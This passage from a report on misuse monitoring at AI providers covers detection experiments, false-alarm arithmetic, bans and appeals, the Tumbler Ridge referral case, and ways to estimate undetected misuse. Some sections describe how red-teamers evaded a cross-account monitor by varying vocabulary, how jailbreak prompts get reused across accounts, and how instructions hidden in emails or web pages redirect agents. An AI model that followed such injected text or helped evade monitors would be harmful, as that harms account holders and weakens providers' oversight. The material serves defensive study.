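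Reading across accounts halved the false alarms needed to catch 85% of the tasks. Even so, flagging 4.30% of the 27,200 harmless conversations in one simulated stream would mean about 1,170 false alarms, and the stream contained only 272 harmful conversations. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The advantage also depended on the amount of harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the cross-account monitor could catch about 85% of the tasks while flagging around 3% of the harmless conversations.

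These catch rates can overstate how much harm a monitor prevented, because a task counted as caught if the monitor stopped any one of its harmful requests, even if the operator had already finished much of the work. The researchers therefore also counted the harmful steps an operator took before the first flag, and used the full length of the task if it was missed. In the heavier traffic, the cross-account monitor caught 85% of tasks, and the count was no more than about 25 steps for 99% of all tasks. A standard monitor caught 68.3%, and the count was no more than about 37 steps for 99% of all tasks.

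Six people who fully understood how the cross-account monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that varying the vocabulary could scatter related requests among different groups and delay a review. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor so that it could compare a request with several groups at once. The monitor also unexpectedly caught many attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people who do this often reuse variations of the same prompt under new accounts.

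This monitor grouped conversations by meaning alone. It had no data on whether two accounts shared a card or an address, so the experiment does not show how much the account links described earlier would add.

### Catching a task at the right moment

Splitting a task within one conversation is easier to detect, because one monitor can check all the pieces. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 versions of such monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. Most versions caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. That limit is suitable for comparing monitors but far too high for a live service, where it could mean 100,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

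The researchers also checked whether the first flag came at a useful time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the whole task. Only 14% to 50% of the harmful conversations got a flag in that period. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that had not yet caused harm. An early flag may interrupt innocent work if the provider uses it to block the conversation, but it matters less if an analyst reviews the conversation the next day and can see how it ended.

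Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that rated an agent's actions. On most of the models they tried, these monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. But a refused request may be good evidence for an investigator looking for people who are trying to misuse a model.

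The benchmark includes another kind of attack, in which somebody hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. A monitor that looked for harmful intent in the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Its AUC rose to 0.985 when it judged the agent's latest action instead. The account holder is the victim in these attacks, so a provider needs to find out who wrote the instruction before it blames a customer for what an agent did.

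A single model wrote all the agents' new messages in these transcripts and simulated the tools they used, so results may differ on real traffic. Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing may be even harder to monitor. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), all four monitors detected a smaller share of malicious computer tasks than of ordinary malicious prompts.

### Comparing metadata with content

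All of these experiments gave the detector text, so none can show how much worse it would have done without the text. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) directly compared detection with and without text, though on a different problem. The study used records of agents calling outside tools, such as calendars and databases. In some sessions, an attacker had tampered with what the agent sent to the tool, what the tool returned, or both.

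The detector scored an AUC of 0.64 when it had only metadata (the name of the tool, the length of its response and a short code computed from the request). The same type of detector scored 0.917 when it had the text, and a simpler type using text scored 0.975. This comparison favored text, because the attacks mostly changed the text and left the metadata alone. A much fairer test would include misuse that changes the metadata, such as a stolen key used from a new country at fifty times the normal volume.

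The text may also have helped the detector by letting it recognise one model's writing style, since all the tampered sessions came from that model while the normal ones came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges this possibility. On a second collection of sessions, with shorter records and subtler attacks, detectors that used text scored only between 0.73 and 0.78.

How the researcher split the data mattered almost as much as the choice between metadata and text. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test sets, the metadata detector's score rose from 0.64 to 0.898, because it had learned which tools went with which tasks. A provider could make the same mistake by training a detector on some of an operator's accounts and testing it on others. Keeping all of an operator's accounts in the same set would prevent this.

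No published experiment appears to compare how well analysts can detect misuse of a model with and without the text of conversations. A provider could run one using cases it has already investigated. Two groups of analysts would review a mix of ordinary accounts and accounts with confirmed misuse. One group would see only billing, login and timing records, and the other would also see the text. The provider would then know how many cases analysts needed the text to identify, at least among the kinds of misuse it already knows how to find.

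## Deciding what to do about a flagged account

When software flags an account, the provider has to decide whether to ignore the flag, slow the account down, close it or call the police. That decision depends on how likely the flag is to be right, and when misuse is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the detector is good.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and that 100 of them are misusing its model. The base rate, meaning the share of all accounts that are misusing the model, is 0.01%. A detector catches 90 of the 100, so its recall (the share of misusing accounts that it flags) is 90%. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,900 honest accounts, or about 5,000. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are in fact misusing the model:

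precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

The same calculation works for any detector:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

A reviewer working through this detector's flags would open about 56 honest accounts for every offender, even though the detector classifies 99.5% of honest accounts correctly.

Better recall would barely help, since catching all 100 offenders would raise precision only to 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise precision to 15%. The provider could also search a smaller group with a higher base rate. If all 100 offenders were among 10,000 new accounts that paid with prepaid cards, the same detector would flag 90 of them and about 50 honest customers, so precision would be about 65%. But this narrower search would miss any offender who paid some other way.

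Another remedy is to act only when two signals both flag an account. Suppose the first signal is a jump in volume and the second, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, is a login from an unfamiliar country. If their errors are independent, the second will flag 81 of the 90 offenders and 25 of the 5,000 honest accounts that the first flagged. Precision rises to 76%, but nine more offenders are missed.

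The signals may well not be independent. A company that launches an agent on rented servers abroad would set off both, much as the badly placed museum sign raised both the tile wear and the headcount. Precision falls quickly as the false alarms overlap:

| Honest accounts with the first flag that also get the second | Offenders flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second signal used | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
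| 0.5% (independent) | 81 | 25 | 76% |
| 10% | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| 80% | 81 | 4,000 | 2.0% |

To measure this overlap, the provider can take the accounts that reviewers cleared after the first flag and calculate the share that the second signal also flags. If that share is 10% rather than 0.5%, the second signal provides much weaker evidence than its own false-alarm rate suggests.

### From watching to calling the police

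A precision of 1.8% is too low for some responses and high enough for others. Acting on a flag is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost it is likely to impose on an honest customer, which gives a minimum:

minimum precision = cost of a mistake ÷ (cost of a mistake + harm prevented)

Suppose each offender would otherwise steal $1,000 worth of model use. If slowing an account down costs an honest customer $5 in delays, the minimum precision is 0.5%, so the provider can slow all 5,090 flagged accounts. If a ban costs an honest customer $2,000 in lost work, the minimum is 67%. Banning all 5,090 accounts would cost honest customers about $10 million to prevent $90,000 of theft. With two independent signals, the precision of 76% would narrowly justify a ban.

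| Response | Evidence it needs | What a mistake costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | One unusual reading | Some privacy, if a person opens the text |
| Limit the rate | A jump in volume or spending | Delays and failed jobs |
| Ask for identity | Signs of false registration, or a request for a sensitive capability | Handing over identity papers, or losing access for want of them |
| Block requests | Content that looks harmful in itself | A refused answer or an interrupted project |
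| Ban the account | A confirmed violation, or several independent signals | All access, perhaps for a whole organisation |
| Tell other providers | Confirmed misuse, and an indicator specific to the operator | Suspicion or bans at several companies |
| Tell the police | Text, read in context by a person, that suggests somebody is in danger | A police visit, arrest or detention |

The order is only approximate. Someone with no passport may prefer a dozen blocked requests to one identity check.

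Milder responses also give the provider time to learn more. If jobs start failing, an honest customer will probably complain to support, while a thief using that customer's key probably won't. OpenAI takes a gradual approach to conversations about violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if the user fixates on seriously harming another person. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Since July, it has also notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

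The provider must also decide whether to ban the whole account or cancel a single key. In a case from Anthropic's September report, attackers spent three weeks using a key that belonged to one of their victims. Banning the account would have harmed that victim again, while cancelling the stolen key would have stopped the attackers from using it and left the victim's other keys working.

Warning other providers about a user is harder to undo than banning the user, because the provider that sends the warning cannot reverse the others' decisions, and the user may never learn where the suspicion began. Companies are most willing to take that risk when children are in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, argues that many organisations must coordinate to stop online predators. It links to Lantern, a programme through which technology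 companies share signals about predators' accounts.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Anthropic (2025) had counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, and the company reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The percentages below follow from Anthropic's two latest sets of figures:

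| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Anthropic reversed fewer than four in every thousand bans in the latest period. The share of mistaken bans may be higher, because many people never appeal. An operator with thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest user may switch to another company's model instead.

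If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have lost accounts by mistake. That is probably too high, since people who know they did nothing wrong have the most reason to appeal. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, the figure would be 42,000. That is almost certainly too low, partly because a reviewer can uphold a wrong ban, especially when rereading the same records that caused the software's mistake.

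The share of appeals that succeeded tripled between the two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more carefully. It does not separate the totals by type of violation. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms. A reversal could therefore concern a traveller wrongly flagged for their location or a novelist whose plot resembled a real crime.

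A provider could estimate how many of its bans are mistakes by having reviewers re-examine a random sample without knowing which users had appealed. If they found 30 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the error rate would be about 3%, give or take a percentage point. For 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 230,000 to 460,000 mistakes.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for child-safety reports and government requests for data, but not for bans or appeals. The company also files content moderation figures under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but adding up the suspensions in them would overstate how many people lost access. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI records warnings to users as suspensions, and that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions.

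In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues stated a rule against banning accounts automatically for appearing in a Clio cluster. The arithmetic supports this rule, because similar wording is one signal with an unknown false-alarm rate. Anthropic's 2026 transparency page does not say whether the rule still holds. It says the company may warn, suspend or terminate users when it learns of a violation, but not how much evidence it needs or whether a person must review the case.

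Software almost certainly decides most of Anthropic's bans. The latest total works out at about 63,000 a day, and reviewing each one for five minutes would take some 650 people working eight hours every day of the week. Automated decisions are compatible with the 2024 statement if the software bans mainly for false registration, unsupported locations or links to known account farms.

OpenAI describes more human involvement, at least for violence. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context and may dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. If OpenAI decides to ban a user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

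A mistaken ban can affect far more than one person. The developers' blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately* cites recent reports of companies losing access to Claude across the whole organisation. Anthropic reduces the harm to individuals by letting those it bans for violating its usage policy log in to export their data. The appeal form is available only to people logged in to the banned account.

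### Identity checks in 2026

An identity check is stricter than a rate limit but milder than a ban. The triggers published so far, such as access to certain capabilities at Anthropic, have little to do with suspicion of misuse. OpenAI's newest trigger is age, and ChatGPT moves users it predicts are under 18 into a restricted version. An adult placed there by mistake can prove their age through Persona, Bot Mutiny reports. Persona also handles Anthropic's photo ID and selfie checks.

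Under OpenAI's rule of one verified account per person, an operator like Moonshot would have needed 5,380 willing people or false identities for its relay accounts. An identity check hinders a lone offender much less, because they need only one identity and may be willing to use their own.

Identity checks mostly burden honest users. If the provider in the worked example asked all 5,090 flagged accounts for identification, about 5,000 innocent people would have to send identity documents to an outside company to expose at most 90 offenders. A single breach at Persona could affect customers of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and people can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. Some people have no acceptable documents, and others have good reasons not to show theirs, such as a dissident who wants help translating a leaflet.

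Age prediction adds another chance of error before the check begins. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) lists it among the weak points of OpenAI's protections for teenagers, and the company has not said how many adults it misclassifies. These mistakes will matter more because OpenAI is working to restrict information about weapons for everyone it predicts to be under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. An adult locksmith misclassified as under 18 might then have to show a passport to get a complete answer about security systems.

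### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, then five students and an education assistant at a school. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that automated software detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required. About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian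 police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's account based on Wall Street Journal reporting. The police confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for recognising repeat offenders had missed. A provider that bans an account but fails to link it to that person's next one loses track of someone it was worried about.

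O'Leary's letter also explained how OpenAI had changed its rule for telling the police about a user. In 2025, a human reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, but it now accepts less evidence of one. A user no longer has to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it to the police.

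According to the letter, work on the new criteria began several months before February 26. The letter does not mention any search through accounts banned under the old rule. A provider that lowers its reporting threshold should search those accounts, because the people it decided not to report may still be dangerous, and somebody has already reviewed their files.

No one knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April and thirty more in September, and the government of British Columbia sued separately on September 21. The plaintiffs in the September suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has yet established how specific the conversations were or who made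 the decision.

Canada may turn some of these choices into legal duties. Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). One advocate quoted in the article said the bill's effectiveness would depend on details still to be worked out.

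### Referrals under the looser rule

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the precision of the referrals. OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots and cited two news reports.

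One of those reports concerned a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was freed on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must therefore have begun around June 20, so this referral cannot be one of the 200. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

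That objection has some merit. A reader who sees only one side of a conversation cannot tell whether the user brought up violence or was going along with a story the model had started.

A deputy in Florida also had only the user's half of the conversation when investigating a 25-year-old whom OpenAI had reported to the FBI for telling ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. The police then visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of many harassing and threatening messages, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Her phone was a source of evidence independent of OpenAI, and it made the case far stronger than the chats alone. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years' probation.

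Part of what he told ChatGPT may have been untrue. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. Although the chats were good evidence of his obsession, they were poor evidence that he had the means to act on it.

Under the formula for minimum precision, a provider that valued a prevented killing at $10 million and put the cost of a mistaken police visit at $10,000 should report anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about to kill. At that threshold, officers would visit 999 harmless people for each dangerous one. The calculation assumes that a visit always prevents the killing and that officers have time for every visit. It also leaves out people with violent thoughts who would stop confiding in a chatbot, including some the chatbot might have steered towards help. Requiring a credible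 and imminent risk sets the bar much higher, but it means the provider will sometimes fail to report someone who goes on to kill.

Child sexual abuse material is easier to report accurately than a planned shooting, which can't be identified from a list of known files. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images, a method that rarely flags an innocent picture. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material.

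Writing about the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* argues that a provider that screens conversations may carry more liability than one that doesn't, because a court can treat it as having taken control of the risk. The provider may then face a negligence claim if it stays silent, or a privacy claim if it reports a user. 정 advises companies to decide in advance who makes referrals and how they will judge the specificity of the threat, the target and the timing, and to record the reasons for each decision in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

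## Estimating what the records miss

Providers can learn of wrongful bans through appeals, but users who evade detection don't report themselves. Misuse that no detector flags stays in the logs, mixed in with ordinary requests. Published cases don't show how much of it there is, because providers choose those cases from what they caught. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven operations that used ChatGPT, which is consistent with a total of 70 or 7,000.

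Published cases also give a distorted picture of offenders. In one of the seven, a romance scam probably run from Cambodia, some workers revealed what they were doing, for example by asking ChatGPT for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer". People who tell the model what they are doing are easier to catch, and easier to write about, than people who don't. A provider may also withhold a case because publishing it would reveal how a detector works.

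### 832 banned accounts

A larger sample has the same problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

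Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 banned accounts, which it calls "just a subset" of the accounts banned in that period. It includes an account only if there was enough detail to match the account's activity to the catalogue. This probably excludes people who asked only a few vague questions and customers whose text Anthropic had not kept because of zero data retention.

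In this sample, 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare tools such as malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving between machines in a network the attacker has already entered. Attackers may use AI less for lateral movement, but detectors may also miss more of it, because the commands can look like a system administrator's daily work, whereas requests for malware are fairly easy to recognise.

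The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. An invented example shows how better detection could produce the whole rise:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk attackers using the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
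| Low-risk attackers the provider catches | 400 | 400 |
| Higher-risk attackers using the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk attackers the provider catches | 200 | 510 |
| Higher-risk share of the catch | 33% | 56% |

The attackers are the same in both halves. The provider has only become better at catching the higher-risk ones. The general relationship is:

higher-risk ÷ low-risk in the catch = (higher-risk ÷ low-risk among all attackers) × (recall for higher-risk ÷ recall for low-risk)

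In Anthropic's figures, the ratio on the left rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. For detection to explain the whole rise, the ratio of Anthropic's recall for higher-risk attackers to its recall for the others would have had to rise by the same factor. That is a big change for one year, but it is possible, because about 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code and a new detector for that product could have changed the sample a great deal. If the ratio of recalls had risen by a factor of only 1.5, the higher-risk share would have reached about 43%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the rise.

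The scoring could also have shifted, because the risk score draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers. If a classifier changed during the year, the same conduct might have received a different score. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves of the year, which is evidence against the idea that investigators just saw more of each account in the second half. That doesn't rule out the possibility that the detector had started finding different people.

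Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk attackers, partly because of this study. Those attackers will therefore probably make up a larger share of the next year's bans even if nobody's behaviour changes. A provider can guard against this by running the old detector alongside the new one and calculating the trend only from accounts the old one flags.

The study also suggests that recall may be lowest for the most dangerous attackers. The 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous attackers often look ordinary in the type and volume of techniques they use. A provider could catch 80% of all attackers and still miss most of this group.

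### When people know about the logs

An offender who knows about a provider's logs has good reason to behave differently, so logging can change the behavior it records, unlike the wear on museum floor tiles, which shows where visitors walk without affecting where they go.

Traces of AI use can disappear when people are observed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed 12.2 million response times from an American mathematics placement test, comparing word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't easily paste. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time unsupervised students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. There was no such fall among supervised students.

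The difference was not purely an effect of being watched, because supervision also made chatbots harder to use. A supervisor in the room is much harder to forget than a log. Keusch and Kreuter point out that people may soon forget an app that measures them in the background, whereas a device worn on the body keeps reminding them. Most of a provider's customers probably think about its logs as little as they would about such an app, but an operator who has lost fifty accounts has been reminded of the monitoring each time.

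Offenders who know their use is logged can stop, move their work to another provider or to a model on their own computer, spread it over more accounts, or describe it as something innocent. All of these responses except stopping may reduce flags while the misuse continues, so a drop in flags after a provider announces a new detector is poor evidence that misuse has dropped.

Some records are harder to falsify than others. Stating a false purpose takes no effort, and giving a false name or a new email address takes very little. Changing a network address requires renting a proxy. Identity checks are harder to beat, at least for an operator with many accounts. Total use is the hardest to understate. Moonshot could divide 30,000 requests a day among 5,380 accounts, but it would still have to make all 30,000 requests to get 30,000 answers.

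In one of OpenAI's February cases, the operators disguised the records that were easy to disguise and left others alone. They used a small group of accounts to write emails to American officials and analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. They connected through VPNs, which hide a machine's network address. But they wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are usual on the mainland, instead of the traditional characters usual in Hong Kong. They also kept mainland business hours. The characters are the better clue, since Hong Kong is in the same time zone as the mainland.

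Faking the hours of activity would once have required staff to work at night. An agent can now do the work at any hour, so a record can become easier to falsify as technology changes. A record that is hard to fake, such as the number of tokens used, may still reveal little about misuse, because honest customers can use just as many.

### Comparing logs with surveys

People report even innocent computer use inaccurately, which would probably limit how well a provider could use surveys to estimate what its logs miss. *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies, mostly of phones and social media. The correlation between self-reported and logged use was 0.38, which means that people's answers accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

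Parry and colleagues also compared group averages, and the average answer was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so no single correction would fix the answers. The logs also had faults, such as counting an app in the background as active use.

People may report their AI use more accurately when asked only whether they used it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave students ChatGPT accounts and allowed one group to use AI. Permission raised the share of students using it by 65.9 percentage points according to the account logs, and by 60.9 points according to the students. The logs and the students' reports agreed less on what the AI was used for. Only 17% of students reported using it for drafting and 14% for editing, both lower than in the logs.

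The survey in that experiment also covered other companies' models, which the ChatGPT logs could not. Use of those models rose by only 2.9 points, which could have been chance. Surveys can also reveal who is using an account. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, 40% of the teachers surveyed had lent their phones to other teachers so that those teachers could use the chatbot. The chatbot's log gave each teacher one pseudonymous identifier, so the borrowers' questions could easily have been mistaken for the owner's.

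Surveys and logs can also agree about ordinary use. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), survey answers from students at an elite American college broadly matched the findings of two studies of conversation logs. The logs came from different students, though, and one set came from volunteers.

Misconduct is harder to ask about because people have a reason to lie. *Artificial Integrity* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) used students' behaviour and writing to find those who had let a chatbot do most of their coursework. More than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it, according to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. Some of the denials may have been true, since the researchers inferred AI use and could have been wrong.

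Surveys can make lying less tempting by asking people about others. *Underreporting of AI use* asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that almost 90% of other students did, according to co-author Alex Imas in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. The researchers think students are hiding their own use out of shame, but KQED notes that they may be overestimating everyone else's.

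A list experiment avoids that difficulty by letting people admit misconduct without identifying themselves. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) showed 457 Vietnamese undergraduates four harmless statements, such as planning to take a summer course, and asked only how many applied. Another 467 saw the same list with a fifth statement added, about having cheated with ChatGPT. The first group averaged 1.821 and the second 2.058, a difference of 0.237, which implies that 23.7% had cheated. Only 9.6% of the first group admitted it when asked directly.

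The students were much more open about future cheating. Asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, almost the same as the 21.6% estimated from a list. Students may have hidden their past cheating, but not their plans, because universities punish cheating that has already happened. Similarly, an AI provider's customers would have the most reason to hide whatever could get them banned.

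This protection makes the estimates less precise. The 23.7% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and the estimates for smaller groups are even rougher. The estimate for women in their later years of study was about 33%, which was 43 points higher than for those in their first two years. This implies an estimate of about minus 10% for women in their first two years, which is impossible because a share of people can't be negative.

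A provider could still use a list experiment to measure common rule-breaking, such as sharing an account or buying access from a reseller, but the method would be impractical for rare crimes. If 1 account holder in 10,000 were misusing a model, the survey would need about 1.7 billion respondents to reduce the standard error to half that rate, assuming answers varied as much as they did in Vietnam. Organised criminals would also be unlikely to respond.

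### Planting test accounts

A provider can measure recall directly by staging misuse itself. Testers open accounts and follow scripts based on known kinds of misuse, without warning the people who run the detectors. If the testers plant 50 networks of accounts and the detectors flag 35, recall is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The testers need to register, pay and connect as an offender would, because an account paid for with the provider's own card tests only part of the system. They should attack only machines that the provider controls. Someone outside the detection team needs a list of the planted accounts, so that no one reports a tester to the police.

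The result depends on how well the testers imitate real offenders. Suppose 25 of the planted networks are clumsy and 25 are careful, and the detectors flag 23 of the clumsy ones and 12 of the careful ones, which gives the 70% recall. If nine in ten real operators are careful, recall for real misuse is only about 52%. Testers could make their scripts more realistic by replaying confirmed cases, but somebody has already caught those, so replaying them would probably make recall look too high.

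### Comparing what two detectors find

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking one catch, putting the fish back, and counting the marks in a second catch. This is called capture and recapture, and a provider can do the same with two detectors. Suppose that detector A finds 200 networks of misusing accounts, detector B finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. A has found 60 of B's 150, or 40%. If A also finds 40% of all networks, its 200 must be 40% of the total, so there are 500:

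total = (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ finds in common = (200 × 150) ÷ 60 = 500

| | B finds it | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds it | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| A misses it | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 500 |

Together the detectors have found 290 networks, so their combined recall is 58%, and 210 remain undetected. Because of chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 420 to 580.

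The bigger problem is that the calculation treats the detectors as independent. Two detectors that read the same logs tend to find the same careless operators and miss the same careful ones. In the next example, the detectors produce exactly the same counts as before, but there are really 1,000 networks:

| | Careless | Careful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number of networks | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
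| A finds | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| B finds | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Both find | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Estimate from the formula | 200 | 800 | 500 |

Careless networks are a fifth of the total but three fifths of those A finds, and B finds them easily too. The detectors therefore have 60 networks in common, instead of the roughly 30 expected if they were independent, which halves the estimate of the total. The real number of unseen networks is 710, more than three times the 210 in the first calculation.

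The formula gives the right answer when the analyst applies it to careless and careful networks separately. In practice, sorting them may be hard, and the estimate for the careful ones depends on an overlap of just six. If the overlap had been four, the estimate would have been 1,200 instead of 800. The estimate also leaves out networks that neither detector could ever find, because they don't affect any of these numbers.

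The estimate can also be too high. If the networks A finds are banned immediately, B may be unable to find them, and the overlap will be too small. Both detectors should search the same period's records before anyone acts on the results. The analyst should also count only confirmed networks, since false alarms lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap.

### Misuse that outsiders find first

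Reports from outsiders can serve as the second detector. Their errors are less likely to match the first detector's because outsiders don't rely on the provider's logs. OpenAI began investigating one of its seven February cases after a lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The case involved a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, used to write articles and posts about African politics. Some of them appeared on Facebook pages posing as African news outlets. OpenAI does not say whether its own systems had already flagged the account.

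Other misses were discovered in the same way. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the police released a name, and some owners of stolen keys learned of the theft from their bills. Each case proves that a detector missed something, but neither these cases nor the provider's own can show how often detectors miss misuse.

To estimate recall, the provider can check how many of the cases reported by outsiders its detectors had already flagged. If they had flagged 24 out of 40, recall would be 60% for the kinds of misuse that outsiders can notice. Readers can report fake news pages, and victims can report scams. When someone asks a model about toxins, there may be no reader or victim to report it, so recall for that kind of misuse could be very different.

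Operators may also use different models at different points in their work, according to OpenAI's report, so one company's records may cover only part of it. The user in the African case asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. OpenAI's records would contain the prompts and the alteration, but not what Gemini did in between.

Refusing a request doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI searched the web and found posts with one of the report's hashtags on several platforms, though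 hardly anyone had seen them.

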